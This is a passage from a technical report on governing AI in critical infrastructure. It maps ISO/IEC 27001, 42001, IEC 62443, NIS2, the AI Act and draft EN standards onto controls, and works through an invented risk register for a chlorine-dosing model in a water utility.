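TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a supplier that claims to follow it promises very little. ISO and IEC are developing a technical specification, TS 22440, to replace it. DIN lists the first part as requirements and describes the second as guidance. The third part contains examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development.

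TS 22440 is to cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI tools that help to develop safety functions. It will supplement existing functional safety standards, including IEC 61508. According to a project summary from the British Standards Institution, the text also considers how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. That would be useful to infrastructure operators, whose security and safety teams often work from separate documents.

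### Should AI control equipment directly?

The main arguments for direct control are speed and efficiency. A model can adjust 20 pumps every few seconds, all night, and respond to changes in demand long before a person would notice them. If every adjustment needed approval, the waterworks would lose most of this benefit, and the staff would soon approve requests without reading them. The limiter and the trip also protect against human mistakes, so installing them for the AI may make the plant safer overall.

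The main argument against direct control is that nobody can yet show that a complex learned model meets the failure rates required for safety functions. It also gives attackers another way to reach the equipment, and staff who rarely run the plant themselves lose the skill to take over. The pump model may save a few per cent on electricity, but one burst main can cost more than years of those savings.

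These arguments support different answers for different tasks. Direct control is reasonable if the process is slow, the plant has a safe state, a conventional system covers every serious hazard, and the AI rarely triggers that system. Filling a reservoir can meet all four conditions. The final decision to trip a pump should stay with conventional logic, because a simple rule works well and engineers can verify it. The hardest cases are tasks such as stabilising a grid, where people may be too slow and no simple fallback is good enough. For these tasks, an operator should start by using the AI only for advice, and give it control only over actions that staff can quickly reverse.

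*Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (Nozomi Networks, 2026), a survey on AI for operational technology (OT) cybersecurity sponsored by two security vendors, found that only 11.9 per cent of respondents had formally mapped which AI decisions could directly affect physical processes, safety systems or continuity of operation. Five per cent already used AI agents in production for OT cybersecurity. These agents can also act on equipment, for example by isolating a controller they have wrongly flagged as compromised. An operator should therefore include its security tools when it lists the AI systems that can start, stop or disconnect equipment.

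## How much does existing information security work already cover?

An operator with a sound information security programme can already protect an AI system the way it protects other software. It can reuse its access rules, encryption and backups almost as they are, but it has to extend other measures, such as its asset list, to cover models and data. Ordinary security work does little to establish whether a model's outputs are right, so the operator needs additional tests, records and limits for that.

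### What an operator usually has

**ISO/IEC 27001** is the usual basis for an information security management system (ISMS). Clauses 4 to 10 require the organisation to define the system's scope, assess and treat risks, audit itself and correct mistakes. Annex A of the 2022 edition lists 93 controls, of which 37 are organisational, 8 concern people, 14 are physical and 34 are technological. The organisation selects the controls it needs to treat its risks and gives its reasons in a "statement of applicability". It also chooses the scope, so if a waterworks certifies only its control centre, the certificate doesn't cover a model that the maintenance department runs in the cloud to predict pump failures.

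**IEC 62443** covers industrial control systems. Under part 3-2, the operator divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between them. Each zone gets a target security level, defined by the attacker it should withstand:

- Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations.
- Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources.
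- Level 3 covers sophisticated attacks by people who know industrial control systems and have moderate resources.
- Level 4 covers the same kind of attack with extensive resources and high motivation.

Part 3-3 lists each level's technical requirements, which concern who can access a system and what they can do in it. A historian at level 3 may be hard to break into, but it will still store a false pressure reading that a compromised sensor sends through a permitted conduit.

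**Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive** requires the organisations it covers to take at least ten kinds of measure: (a) risk analysis and security policies, (b) incident handling, (c) backups and business continuity, (d) supply chain security, (e) secure purchasing, development and maintenance, (f) checks on whether the measures work, (g) basic cyber hygiene and training, (h) cryptography, (i) staff security, access control and asset management, and (j) multi-factor authentication and secure communications. In Germany, section 30 of the BSI Act contains the same list. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is good evidence for many of these measures, but it doesn't prove compliance with NIS2, partly because its scope may be narrower than the law's.

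### Controls that carry over unchanged

In the table, "SR" is the abbreviation IEC 62443-3-3 uses for a system requirement.

| Control | ISO/IEC 27001, Annex A | IEC 62443-3-3 | NIS2, Article 21(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | 5.15, 8.3 | SR 1.1, SR 2.1 | (i), (j) |
| Encryption | 8.24 | SR 4.1, SR 4.3 | (h) |
| Backup | 8.13 | SR 7.3 | (c) |
| Network separation | 8.22 | SR 5.1 | No separate item |

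A model is a file on a server, so controls that keep intruders off the server also stop them from replacing the model. These controls deserve priority even in a plant with a lot of AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks in the year covered by its November 2026 review. Most successful attacks still used known vulnerabilities, weak credentials or social engineering, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

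Existing access control rules still work for an LLM assistant if it searches with the rights of the person who asks. If the waterworks instead connects the assistant to its document store through an account that can read everything, any employee can ask it for the alarm codes of a pumping station, even if the store would have refused to show that employee the file.

### Controls that must be extended

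| Control | Existing requirement | Addition for AI | Where the addition comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset list | ISO/IEC 27001 A.5.9; IEC 62443-3-3 SR 7.8; NIS2 (i) | Models, training data, prompts, and AI inside purchased equipment | ISO/IEC 42001 A.4.2 to A.4.5 |
| Change control | ISO/IEC 27001 A.8.32; NIS2 (e) | Retraining, new data sources, edited prompts, and a vendor's switch to another model | EN 18286, clause 9.3 in the draft |
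| Logging | ISO/IEC 27001 A.8.15; IEC 62443-3-3 SR 2.8 | Inputs, outputs and the model version behind each output | AI Act Articles 12 and 26(6); ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2.8 |
| Incident handling | ISO/IEC 27001 A.5.24 to A.5.26; NIS2 (b) | A way to report wrong outputs and suspend the model | AI Act Article 26(5) |

Change control is the easiest of these to get wrong. In conventional software, someone edits the code and opens a change request. But a scheduled job can retrain a model without anyone editing a line of code, and a cloud vendor can replace an LLM without changing its name or address. Neither event triggers the normal procedure. The waterworks could treat every new model file as a change and give routine retraining a standing approval with conditions. One condition could be that the new version finds at least as many known faults in a fixed test set as the old one. For a cloud model,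 the contract has to require advance notice of any replacement.

Logging every input to a model that reads 200 sensors once a second means recording about 17 million readings a day. The historian already stores them, so the model's log could contain only the time, the model version, the output and a reference to the readings. This works only if the historian keeps exactly the readings the model received. Many historians compress old data by dropping small changes, and an investigator who runs the model again on compressed readings may get a different output.

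### Controls that are new

| Control | Where it comes from | Nearest existing control | What that control misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests against adversarial inputs | AI Act Article 15(5); prEN 18282, clause 11 | ISO/IEC 27001 A.8.29; IEC 62443-3-3 SR 3.5 | Valid inputs that mislead the model |
| Provenance of training data | AI Act Article 10(2)(b); ISO/IEC 42001 A.7.5 | ISO/IEC 27001 A.5.9 | Where the data came from and who changed them |
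| Drift limits | AI Act Article 26(5); ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2.6 | ISO/IEC 27001 A.8.16; IEC 62443-3-3 SR 6.2 | Accuracy that declines without any attack |

The AI Act articles apply only to high-risk systems. If a pump-failure model is outside that class, the waterworks decides whether to use these controls.

Existing controls fall short. Input validation under SR 3.5, for example, checks whether an input has the right form and lies within the permitted range. It would accept a thousand slightly false pressure readings that together hide a leak, if each one is within range. A penetration test doesn't help much either, because the tester looks for a way into the system and may never test the model.

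ISO/IEC 27001 requires an asset to have an owner, but the current owner of a data set may not know its history. A provenance record for the pump model would include details of the sensors and their calibration, who labelled past failures, and which records were removed. The waterworks should start the provenance record when it collects the data, since it can rarely reconstruct these details years later.

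A drift limit is a value at which staff must investigate, retrain or stop using the model. A limit on the share of failures missed may not be enough on its own, because failures can be rare. Suppose the waterworks has 20 pump failures a year and the model normally misses 10 per cent of them. A model that hasn't deteriorated would still miss four or more in about 13 per cent of years, so four misses in one year would be weak evidence of deterioration. The waterworks can get an earlier warning by also monitoring the inputs. For example, it could investigate if more than 5 per cent of a week's vibration readings lie outside the range in the training data.

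### Requirements that pull against each other

| Requirement | Competing requirement | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Patch known vulnerabilities (ISO/IEC 27001 A.8.8) and retrain a drifting model (ISO/IEC 42001 A.6.2.6) | Reassess after a substantial modification (AI Act Article 43(4)); review changes to safety systems (IEC 61511, clause 17) | Define planned changes in the original assessment |
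| Keep logs for at least six months (AI Act Article 26(6)) | Collect and keep no more personal data than necessary (GDPR Article 5(1)(c) and (e)) | Remove names and limit access to the logs |
| Separate the plant from outside networks (IEC 62443-3-3 SR 5.1) | Let the provider monitor the system after sale (AI Act Article 72) | Export agreed data in one direction |

The AI Act's definitions partly resolve the conflict over retraining. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, the October 2025 draft standard on quality management, repeats them with small changes. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it affects compliance, or if it changes the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

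A supplier can therefore describe routine retraining before it sells the pressure monitor. The description might allow new readings from the same sensors, keep the model's architecture fixed and require each version to detect a minimum share of simulated leaks. If the waterworks later adds acoustic sensors, that change falls outside the description. The waterworks may then have made a substantial modification itself and taken on the provider's duties, so it should ask the supplier before adding the sensors.

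Security patches are harder to plan because a flaw in a machine learning library may need a fix within days, and the fix can slightly change the model's calculations. The operator can run the same test data through the model before and after the patch to check whether the outputs have changed. If the results aren't ready in time, the operator can block access to the vulnerable server or use the conventional controller until they are.

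Logs of an LLM assistant can contain the names of employees, customers' addresses and remarks about a colleague's work. Article 26(6) makes the six-month minimum subject to other laws, data protection law in particular, so the operator can't simply keep everything. It can replace names with codes, store the key separately and allow access only for investigations. Sensor logs raise this problem less often, although smart meter readings can reveal when people are at home.

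The provider's monitoring can conflict with the plant's zones because the provider needs performance data, while the operator wants as few outside connections as possible. A weekly file sent through a one-way link may satisfy both, but it would be too slow for a provider that has to detect an attack within minutes. In that case, the operator has to do that monitoring itself.

### ISO/IEC 42001 beside ISO/IEC 27001

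ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, has the same clause structure as ISO/IEC 27001, from the organisation's context in clause 4 to improvement in clause 10, because ISO uses a common template for management system standards. An operator with an ISMS already knows how to set a policy, train staff, control documents, run internal audits and hold management reviews.

An ISMS under ISO/IEC 27001 protects information, while an AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the organisation develops, provides or uses AI, including effects on people outside it. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore requires an AI system impact assessment (clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4), which has no counterpart in ISO/IEC 27001. A water company might use that assessment to check whether a leak model trained mostly on newer pipes leaves poorer districts with slower repairs.

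Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls in nine groups: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, life cycle, data, information for interested parties, use, and relations with suppliers and customers. None of the groups is devoted to security. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has shown that it manages AI in an orderly way, but a buyer still needs evidence that the supplier can keep intruders away from the model.

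A combined audit saves time on the shared clauses because the auditor can examine one internal audit programme, one management review and one procedure for correcting mistakes. Each standard still needs its own risk assessment, statement of applicability and check of controls. The International Accreditation Forum's rules for integrated audits (MD 11) limit the reduction to 20 per cent of the total time, so if separate audits would take ten and six days, the combined audit must last at least 12.8 days. A small utility may gain more from maintaining one set of procedures all year than from saving about three days of audit time.

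### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the AI Act

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. Following ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, creates no presumption of conformity with this requirement because the standard is not harmonised. According to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office signalled as early as May 2024 that the standard did not completely match the Act's final wording.

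The European standards bodies wrote EN 18286 for this purpose instead. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The table compares the three standards, and its details of EN 18286 come from the October 2025 draft.

| | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | Any organisation | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones |
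| What it manages | Information security | AI activities | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Main concern in risk assessment | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | The organisation's AI objectives, and effects on people and society | Harm to people, property or the environment |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | None | None | Presumption of conformity with Article 17 |

The difference in purpose comes from how the standards define their terms. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation sets its own AI objectives and decides how much risk it accepts. CEN-CENELEC's draft EN 18286 defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and notes that the quality standard ISO 9001 differs by also including customers' expectations. A pressure monitor that satisfies every customer could therefore still fail under the draft if its technical documentation is incomplete.

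EN 18286 also covers legal duties that fall outside a general management standard, such as monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The draft requires the provider to set out a strategy for meeting the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For each requirement, the provider may use harmonised standards, common specifications adopted by the Commission, other standards or its own technical solution, which leaves room for specialised products.

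CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates for most operators when it says that the standard "changes everything". A waterworks that buys its pressure monitor doesn't need the standard, and one that builds a high-risk monitor for its own use still has to meet the Act's technical requirements separately.

Existing work remains useful because the draft does not require a separate quality management system and encourages providers to build its requirements into their current processes. Two annexes match its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Each annex is one page long, so providers can use it to find the right procedure in their own manuals but will have to judge for themselves whether that procedure is sufficient.

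### What published crosswalks offer

In July 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the AI Controls Matrix, one of the largest ready-made crosswalks. Its first version maps 243 control objectives in 18 domains to documents including ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and the BSI's AIC4. It builds on the association's Cloud Controls Matrix, whose version 4 has 197 controls in 17 domains, and adds a domain for model security. Judging by these counts, most of the AI matrix is probably still cloud security. This is consistent with NIST's outline for predictive AI, which keeps the wording of the existing controls.

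NIST also offers a crosswalk between its AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001. An operator that follows the NIST framework can use the crosswalk to find the evidence a certification auditor would want.

Crosswalk tables save a lot of reading, but the requirements they match may not demand the same work. One document may require a provider to "consider" adversarial inputs, while another requires a test report. If a table puts both in one row, an operator may believe that meeting the first also meets the second. The operator should compare the original wording wherever a gap could cause an outage or injury.

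The number of matches is also a poor measure of the remaining effort. If a crosswalk shows that an operator already meets 90 of 100 requirements, the other ten may include adversarial tests that it has neither the staff nor the tools to run. The operator might write the missing provenance rule in an afternoon, but could need years to collect data on enough pump failures to test the model.

### How Britain added AI to an existing framework

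The NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) for operators of essential services has no separate AI programme. Version 4.0 of August 2025 has four objectives, 14 principles and 41 contributing outcomes, according to the security vendor Akamai. Each outcome has indicators of good practice, which help an assessor decide whether the operator has achieved it.

An earlier version of the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework dealt with AI mainly in its sections on automated functions and automated decision-making. UKAuthority's *NCSC releases latest cyber assessment framework* reports that the NCSC said it would consider AI in more detail in the next edition. HTN's *Four updates to Cyber Assessment Framework focus on AI cyber risks* (2025) lists better coverage of AI-related cyber risks as one of four changes in version 4.0, along with changes concerning attackers' methods and motives, secure software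 development, and threat detection.

Nearly all British bodies with powers over cybersecurity now use the framework, Computer Weekly reports. According to *What's New?* by the consultancy Arcanum Cyber, operators will have to update their supporting documents for version 4.0, but each regulator decides when its operators have to meet it. Two operators in different sectors may therefore face different expectations for the same AI product. The NCSC is working to make the framework easier to use, techUK reported in November 2026.

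The British approach suits operators with small teams, because they can include a pump model in an assessment they already have to do. But the model is easy to overlook, because none of the 14 principles is specifically about AI. An operator can prevent this by listing the model among the systems that support its essential service and applying each relevant outcome to it.

### A bill of materials for AI

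Most infrastructure operators buy their AI, so they depend on suppliers for much of the information these controls need. NIS2 Article 21(2)(d) already requires operators to manage supplier risks, and ISO/IEC 27001 covers the subject in controls A.5.19 to A.5.23. Neither specifies what a supplier should disclose about a model.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) proposed such a list on 12 May, in *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. Germany and Italy led the work, which develops a concept from BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The list has 50 elements in seven clusters. The last column shows what a supplier might enter for the pump-failure model.

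| Cluster | Elements | Possible entry for the pump model |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata about the list itself | 10 | Author, date, version and digital signature |
| System properties | 9 | Vibration readings travel from the historian to the model and warnings to the maintenance office |
| Models | 13 | Version, producer, known limitations, training method and hash of the model file |
| Data sets | 10 | Readings from 60 pumps, who labelled the failures, and whether the data are confidential |
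| Infrastructure | 2 | Software libraries needed to run the model, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security properties | 4 | Access controls, certificates and a link to known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Results of robustness tests, uptime and response time |

These elements add to the normal software bill of materials. An AI system also contains ordinary software, so a contract should ask for both lists. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) changed the general list soon afterwards, on 29 July, with the support of agencies from several continents.

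The lists are useful in practice when someone discovers a flaw, such as a popular library that runs malicious code hidden in model files. A waterworks without an inventory has to write to every AI supplier and wait for answers. With searchable lists, it can find the affected systems in minutes and isolate them first. It can also search for systems that depend on a poisoned public data set or on a base model that several suppliers have adapted, which an ordinary inventory would not reveal.

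The German trade magazine IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme* expects the guidance to make procurement more work but also to strengthen buyers' position towards suppliers. Because the list is voluntary, that stronger position depends on the contract. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) says the list could also help companies meet some obligations under the EU AI Act. Suppliers of high-risk systems will need much of the same information for their technical documentation anyway, which should make it harder for them to refuse to give it to buyers.

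A supplier can complete the list without revealing much. The G7 group allows "unknown" for some entries, such as a model's version or hash, if whoever compiles the list lacks the information. For data provenance, a supplier could write "customer data and public sources", which completes the entry but would not help a waterworks find out whether poisoned records reached its model. The buyer should specify the necessary detail in the tender and ask why any entry is "unknown".

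Monthly retraining also puts the list out of date, because each new version changes the model's hash, its date and possibly its data. If the waterworks retrains the model on its own readings, it knows more about the new data than the supplier does. The G7 guidance allows someone other than the producer to write a list, so the waterworks could update those entries itself. Updating them by hand 12 times a year is likely to cause mistakes, so the retraining software should generate them automatically.

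The group discussed adding an element for an AI system's autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may cover it in safety rules. This omission is serious for a plant, because a compromise is far worse if the model can stop a pump on its own. An operator should add a field listing the equipment the system can start, stop or adjust without a person's approval.

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also warns that a bill of materials does not secure the supply chain by itself and has to feed into tools such as vulnerability scanners. Even those tools won't detect poisoned data, so the waterworks still has to test the model it receives.

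## How do AI risk assessment and infrastructure risk assessment fit together?

An operator can keep AI and infrastructure risk assessments in one risk register if it scores each risk separately for its effect on the organisation, on people's health and rights, and on the supply of the service. The standards and laws behind these assessments cover different losses under the word "risk" and let different parties decide how much risk is acceptable, so the same risk can rank first in one assessment and last in another.

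### Three meanings of "risk"

**Risk to the organisation.** ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, so an unexpected saving and a fine both count. The organisation sets its scope and criteria, then identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks. It can treat a risk by avoiding the activity, changing the likelihood or consequences, sharing the risk through a contract or insurance, or knowingly keeping it. Throughout the process, it monitors and records the results and consults the people concerned. ISO has marked the standard for revision.

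ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection — Guidance on managing information security risks* (2022), or ISO/IEC 27005, applies the same definition of risk to information. Typically, the risk is that a threat will exploit a vulnerability in an information asset and harm the organisation. The steps are similar, but every risk has an owner with authority to manage it, and the organisation compares its chosen controls with Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001.

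ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, follows ISO 31000 clause by clause and adds advice where AI makes a difference. It adds nothing to three of the general principles, but a lot on consulting outsiders and keeping up with change. Its annexes list 11 objectives, such as robustness and fairness, and seven groups of risk sources, such as the level of automation, according to the contents of the German edition, DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2025). ISO/IEC 23894 also warns that standards define "risk" in significantly different ways, which often causes confusion.

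**Risk to people.** The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the text as amended in July 2026, the provider takes four steps:

1. It identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks of that use and of foreseeable misuse.
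3. It evaluates further risks that come to light after sale.
4. It adopts measures, starting with a safer design, followed by protective measures, and then information and training for the deployer.

Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information.

The draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), turns the article into a procedure. It considers both the probability and the severity of harm. The provider sets criteria for acceptable risk, identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, tests the system and adds controls. The provider then evaluates the remaining risk, first for each risk and then for the whole system, and keeps collecting information after sale. The draft is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", and damage to critical infrastructure counts only if it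 can affect people. The German public enquiry ended on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

**Risk to the service.** The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) defines risk as the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident. The operator looks for threats, vulnerabilities and hazards that could lead to an incident, and evaluates how badly each would disrupt the service. It also has to consider which other sectors depend on it and which it depends on. The directive's *Article 12 Risk assessment by critical entities* (2022) requires a new assessment whenever necessary, and at least every four years.

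### Who decides that a remaining risk is acceptable?

| Document | Likelihood of what? | Who accepts what remains? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 | Events and their consequences | The organisation; top management is accountable |
| ISO/IEC 27005 | Events and their consequences | The owner of the risk |
| AI Act Article 9, prEN 18228 | Harm to people | The provider, against criteria it has set itself |
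| CER | The incident | No formal acceptance; the operator chooses "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and the authority can order it to correct breaches |

The middle column matters because CER and prEN 18228 can treat the same event differently. If a chlorine alarm sounds just in time, the event can still be an incident under CER because it could have disrupted the supply. Under prEN 18228, it adds nothing to the probability of harm because nobody drank the water.

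Article 9 requires only that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who decides. CEN-CENELEC assigns that decision to the provider and requires objective criteria, but sets no acceptable level. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also leaves the level to each organisation. A supplier can therefore accept a risk on behalf of people who will never see its risk documentation. The utility that buys the product should at least find out which risk the supplier accepted.

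ISO/IEC 27005 leaves the decision to accept a risk closest to the people doing the work. According to PECB's *ISO/IEC 27005:2022 Main Changes and Implications*, the 2022 edition replaced a separate acceptance stage with a decision at the end of risk treatment. This is practical for a risk such as a lost laptop, but a head of IT should not be the only person to accept the risk of contaminated drinking water.

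### An invented case: a model that recommends chlorine doses

This example uses an invented water utility, and its risks and scores are also invented. The utility supplies 600,000 people from one treatment works and can store little treated water. It wants a model that recommends a chlorine dose every 15 minutes to a technician, who sets the dosing pump. Too little chlorine lets germs survive, and too much can irritate people and spoil the taste. The model runs in the supplier's cloud, and the supplier retrains it every month on the works' sensor history. The example assumes that the model is high-risk under the AI Act, though a supplier might dispute this.

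The utility considers four risks:

- **Poisoned sensor history.** An attacker changes old readings, and the retrained model recommends too little chlorine.
- **Drift.** In a dry summer the utility switches from reservoir water to river water, which uses up more chlorine than the model expects.
- **Cloud failure.** The recommendations stop. The technicians dose by hand and reduce the works' output while they do so.
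- **Staff who stop checking.** After months of good recommendations, the technicians accept every one.

It scores likelihood from 1 to 5: less than once in 100 years (1), once in 10 to 100 years (2), once in one to ten years (3), one to ten times a year (4), and more often (5). Severity needs a separate scale for each kind of loss:

| Severity | Organisation | People | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below €10,000 | Bad taste | Lower pressure in some homes |
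| 2 | €10,000 to €100,000 | Brief irritation | A few streets for some hours |
| 3 | €100,000 to €1 million | Several people mildly ill | A district for up to a day |
| 4 | €1 million to €10 million | Many people ill, some in hospital | The whole city for up to a day |
| 5 | Above €10 million | Deaths | The whole city for several days |

The supply column follows the factors by which CER judges a disruption: how many users it affects, for how long and over what area. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives these scores:

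| Risk | Organisation | People | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sensor history | 2 × 4 = **8** | 1 × 4 = **4** | 2 × 3 = **6** |
| Drift after a change of source | 3 × 2 = **6** | 3 × 3 = **9** | 3 × 1 = **3** |
| Cloud failure | 4 × 1 = **4** | 1 × 2 = **2** | 4 × 2 = **8** |
| Staff who stop checking | 3 × 1 = **3** | 2 × 3 = **6** | 2 × 1 = **2** |

Each column has a different risk at the top. Poisoning costs the organisation most, because the utility has to investigate the attack, check every sensor and rebuild the model, even if a technician notices the odd doses in time. Drift ranks highest for people. A few mild stomach upsets are still harm, even though they cost the utility little because people may never trace them to the works. Cloud failure ranks highest for supply because it happens often and slows the works each time.

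The likelihoods within a row differ because each one is for a different consequence. An attacker might poison the history once in 50 years, but people fall ill only if the technicians and the chlorine alarm also miss the low dose.

A utility that already analyses the business impact of outages shouldn't simply reuse that analysis for the model. NIST's *Using Business Impact Analysis to Inform Risk Prioritization and Response* points out that traditional analyses rank systems mainly by the length and cost of an outage, and it extends the method to losses of integrity and confidentiality. An analysis based on outages would miss a poisoned chlorine model, because the model stays online.

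#### What the scores hide

In the organisation column, poisoning scores 8 and drift scores 6, but poisoning costs about ten times as much per year on average. The scores understate the difference because each step on the cost scale is a factor of ten, as is each of the middle steps on the likelihood scale. Using the middle of each range, poisoning costs about €3 million once in 30 years, or €100,000 a year, while drift costs about €30,000 once in three years, or €10,000 a year.

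Adding the two numbers would suit these scales better than multiplying them, because one point means a factor of ten. The sums are 6 for poisoning and 5 for drift, and the top risk in each column stays the same. Multiplication is still common because it is familiar, and it does little harm as long as nobody treats a score as a measurement.

### One register for all three

The law allows an operator to combine these risk assessments. Under CER, it can reuse assessments it made for other laws, and the authority may declare them sufficient in whole or in part. Article 9(10) of the AI Act gives a similar option to providers that already have to manage risks under other EU laws. The poisoning belongs mainly in the NIS2 analysis, and the change of source water in the CER assessment. The operator can keep both in one register and label each entry with the law it falls under.

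The three scores in each row should stay separate. If the utility added them, poisoning and drift would tie at 18 points, cloud failure would have 14, and staff who stop checking would come last with 11, although they are the second greatest danger to people. A low cost to the utility also doesn't make a health risk acceptable under Article 9.

The utility instead sets a limit for each column: 6 for the organisation, 4 for people and 6 for supply. It treats a risk if any score exceeds its limit. All four risks have at least one score above its limit, but if the register had included only the organisation column, the utility would have treated only poisoning.

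| Risk | Measure | Scores afterwards (organisation / people / supply) | Owner | Score again when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sensor history | Compare the history with laboratory samples before each retraining | 4 / 4 / 3 | Head of OT security | Access rights or data sources change |
| Drift | Switch the model off when the source changes, until it passes tests on the new water | 3 / 3 / 3 | Water quality manager | The utility plans a new source |
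| Cloud failure | Keep a dosing table and practise with it every month, so that output can stay normal | 4 / 2 / 4 | Head of operations | The supplier changes its hosting |
| Staff who stop checking | Once a shift, have the technician enter a dose before seeing the model's | 3 / 3 / 2 | Control-room manager | Technicians almost never overrule the model |

The utility also needs to record the evidence for each score, what the dosing depends on (electricity, telecoms, the cloud) and who depends on the water, such as hospitals. Without the entries on dependence, the register would work well for ISO/IEC 27005 but would not fully cover what CER requires.

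Poisoning still scores 4 for people after treatment, which is within the limit. Because the score multiplies likelihood by severity, a very rare but very serious poisoning scores the same as a frequent bad taste. The utility could therefore send every risk with a severity of 4 or 5 for people to top management, whatever its score.

The last row differs from the others because inattentive staff do no harm until the model is wrong. Their inattention makes harm from poisoning and drift more likely, so the utility should link the three rows and revise them together. Otherwise it may list a technician's check as protection against poisoning in one row and record in another that technicians no longer do the check.

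### The same model sets the dose itself

Now suppose the model controls the dosing pump directly. The fourth risk changes, because there is no recommendation left to check. The danger is now that technicians who haven't dosed by hand for a year can't take over. Before any new measures, the utility might score the risks like this:

| Risk | Organisation | People | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned sensor history | 2 × 5 = **10** | 2 × 4 = **8** | 2 × 4 = **8** |
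| Drift after a change of source | 3 × 3 = **9** | 3 × 4 = **12** | 3 × 3 = **9** |
| Cloud failure | 4 × 3 = **12** | 3 × 3 = **9** | 4 × 4 = **16** |
| Staff who can't take over | 2 × 3 = **6** | 2 × 3 = **6** | 2 × 3 = **6** |

Cloud failure was a nuisance in the first version and is now the top risk for both the organisation and the supply. Without the cloud, the pump gets no instructions and the works has to stop. Among the risks to people, cloud failure rises from last to second, because the pump may keep its last setting for a while as the flow changes. Running the model inside the plant would remove most of this risk. A conventional controller that doses in proportion to the flow, and takes over at preset fallback thresholds, would deal with much of the rest.

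A measure against drift can lower one risk score and raise another. If a separate analyser stops the waterworks whenever the chlorine falls too low, the score for people drops from 12 to 4 (1 × 4). But each stop cuts off the whole city's water, so the score for supply rises from 9 to 12 (3 × 4). The utility could build a tank that holds half a day's treated water. Engineers would then have time to correct the dose before the taps run dry, which would bring the supply score down to 6 (3 × 2). If the utility had assessed only harm to people, it would have approved the automatic shutdown without seeing the need for a tank.

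The risk that technicians can't take over comes last in every column. This is misleading, because handling each of the other three risks depends on the technicians when the automatic fallback fails.

If the utility connects an advisory product to the pump on its own initiative, it may also become the provider under the AI Act. It would then have to judge the remaining health risk itself.

### Scoring attacks without statistics

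The likelihood of poisoning is the least reliable number in both tables. ISO 31000 allows subjective estimates of likelihood, but warns that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, especially if the consequences are severe, and advises combining several techniques.

The utility's own history is of little help. After ten years without a known attack, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 a year (about one attack every three years) at 95 per cent confidence. The combined record of 200 similar utilities, also without a known attack in ten years, could put the rate below one attack in about 670 years per utility. But it isn't safe to assume, as this calculation does, that they noticed every attack or that attackers won't become more interested in AI.

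It helps to split the likelihood of harm into two factors, how often attacks happen and what share of them cause harm. The supplier can test the second. Suppose it poisons 40 copies of the training data in different ways, and in six cases the retrained model recommends a dangerously low dose that passes every later check. The chance of harm per attack is then about 15 per cent. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds they have set in advance, so the supplier should already have a suitable test set-up.

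The utility can only guess the attack frequency, but it can test a range. With one attack every three years, harm would occur about once in 20 years, which is a likelihood of 2. With one attack in 100 years, harm would occur about once in 670 years, which is a likelihood of 1. In the advisory version, the score for people is then 8, well above the limit, or 4, just within it. Since nobody knows which is right, the utility should treat the risk as an 8. If both scores were within the limit, more precise attack statistics would not change the decision.

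### Retraining and the four-year cycle

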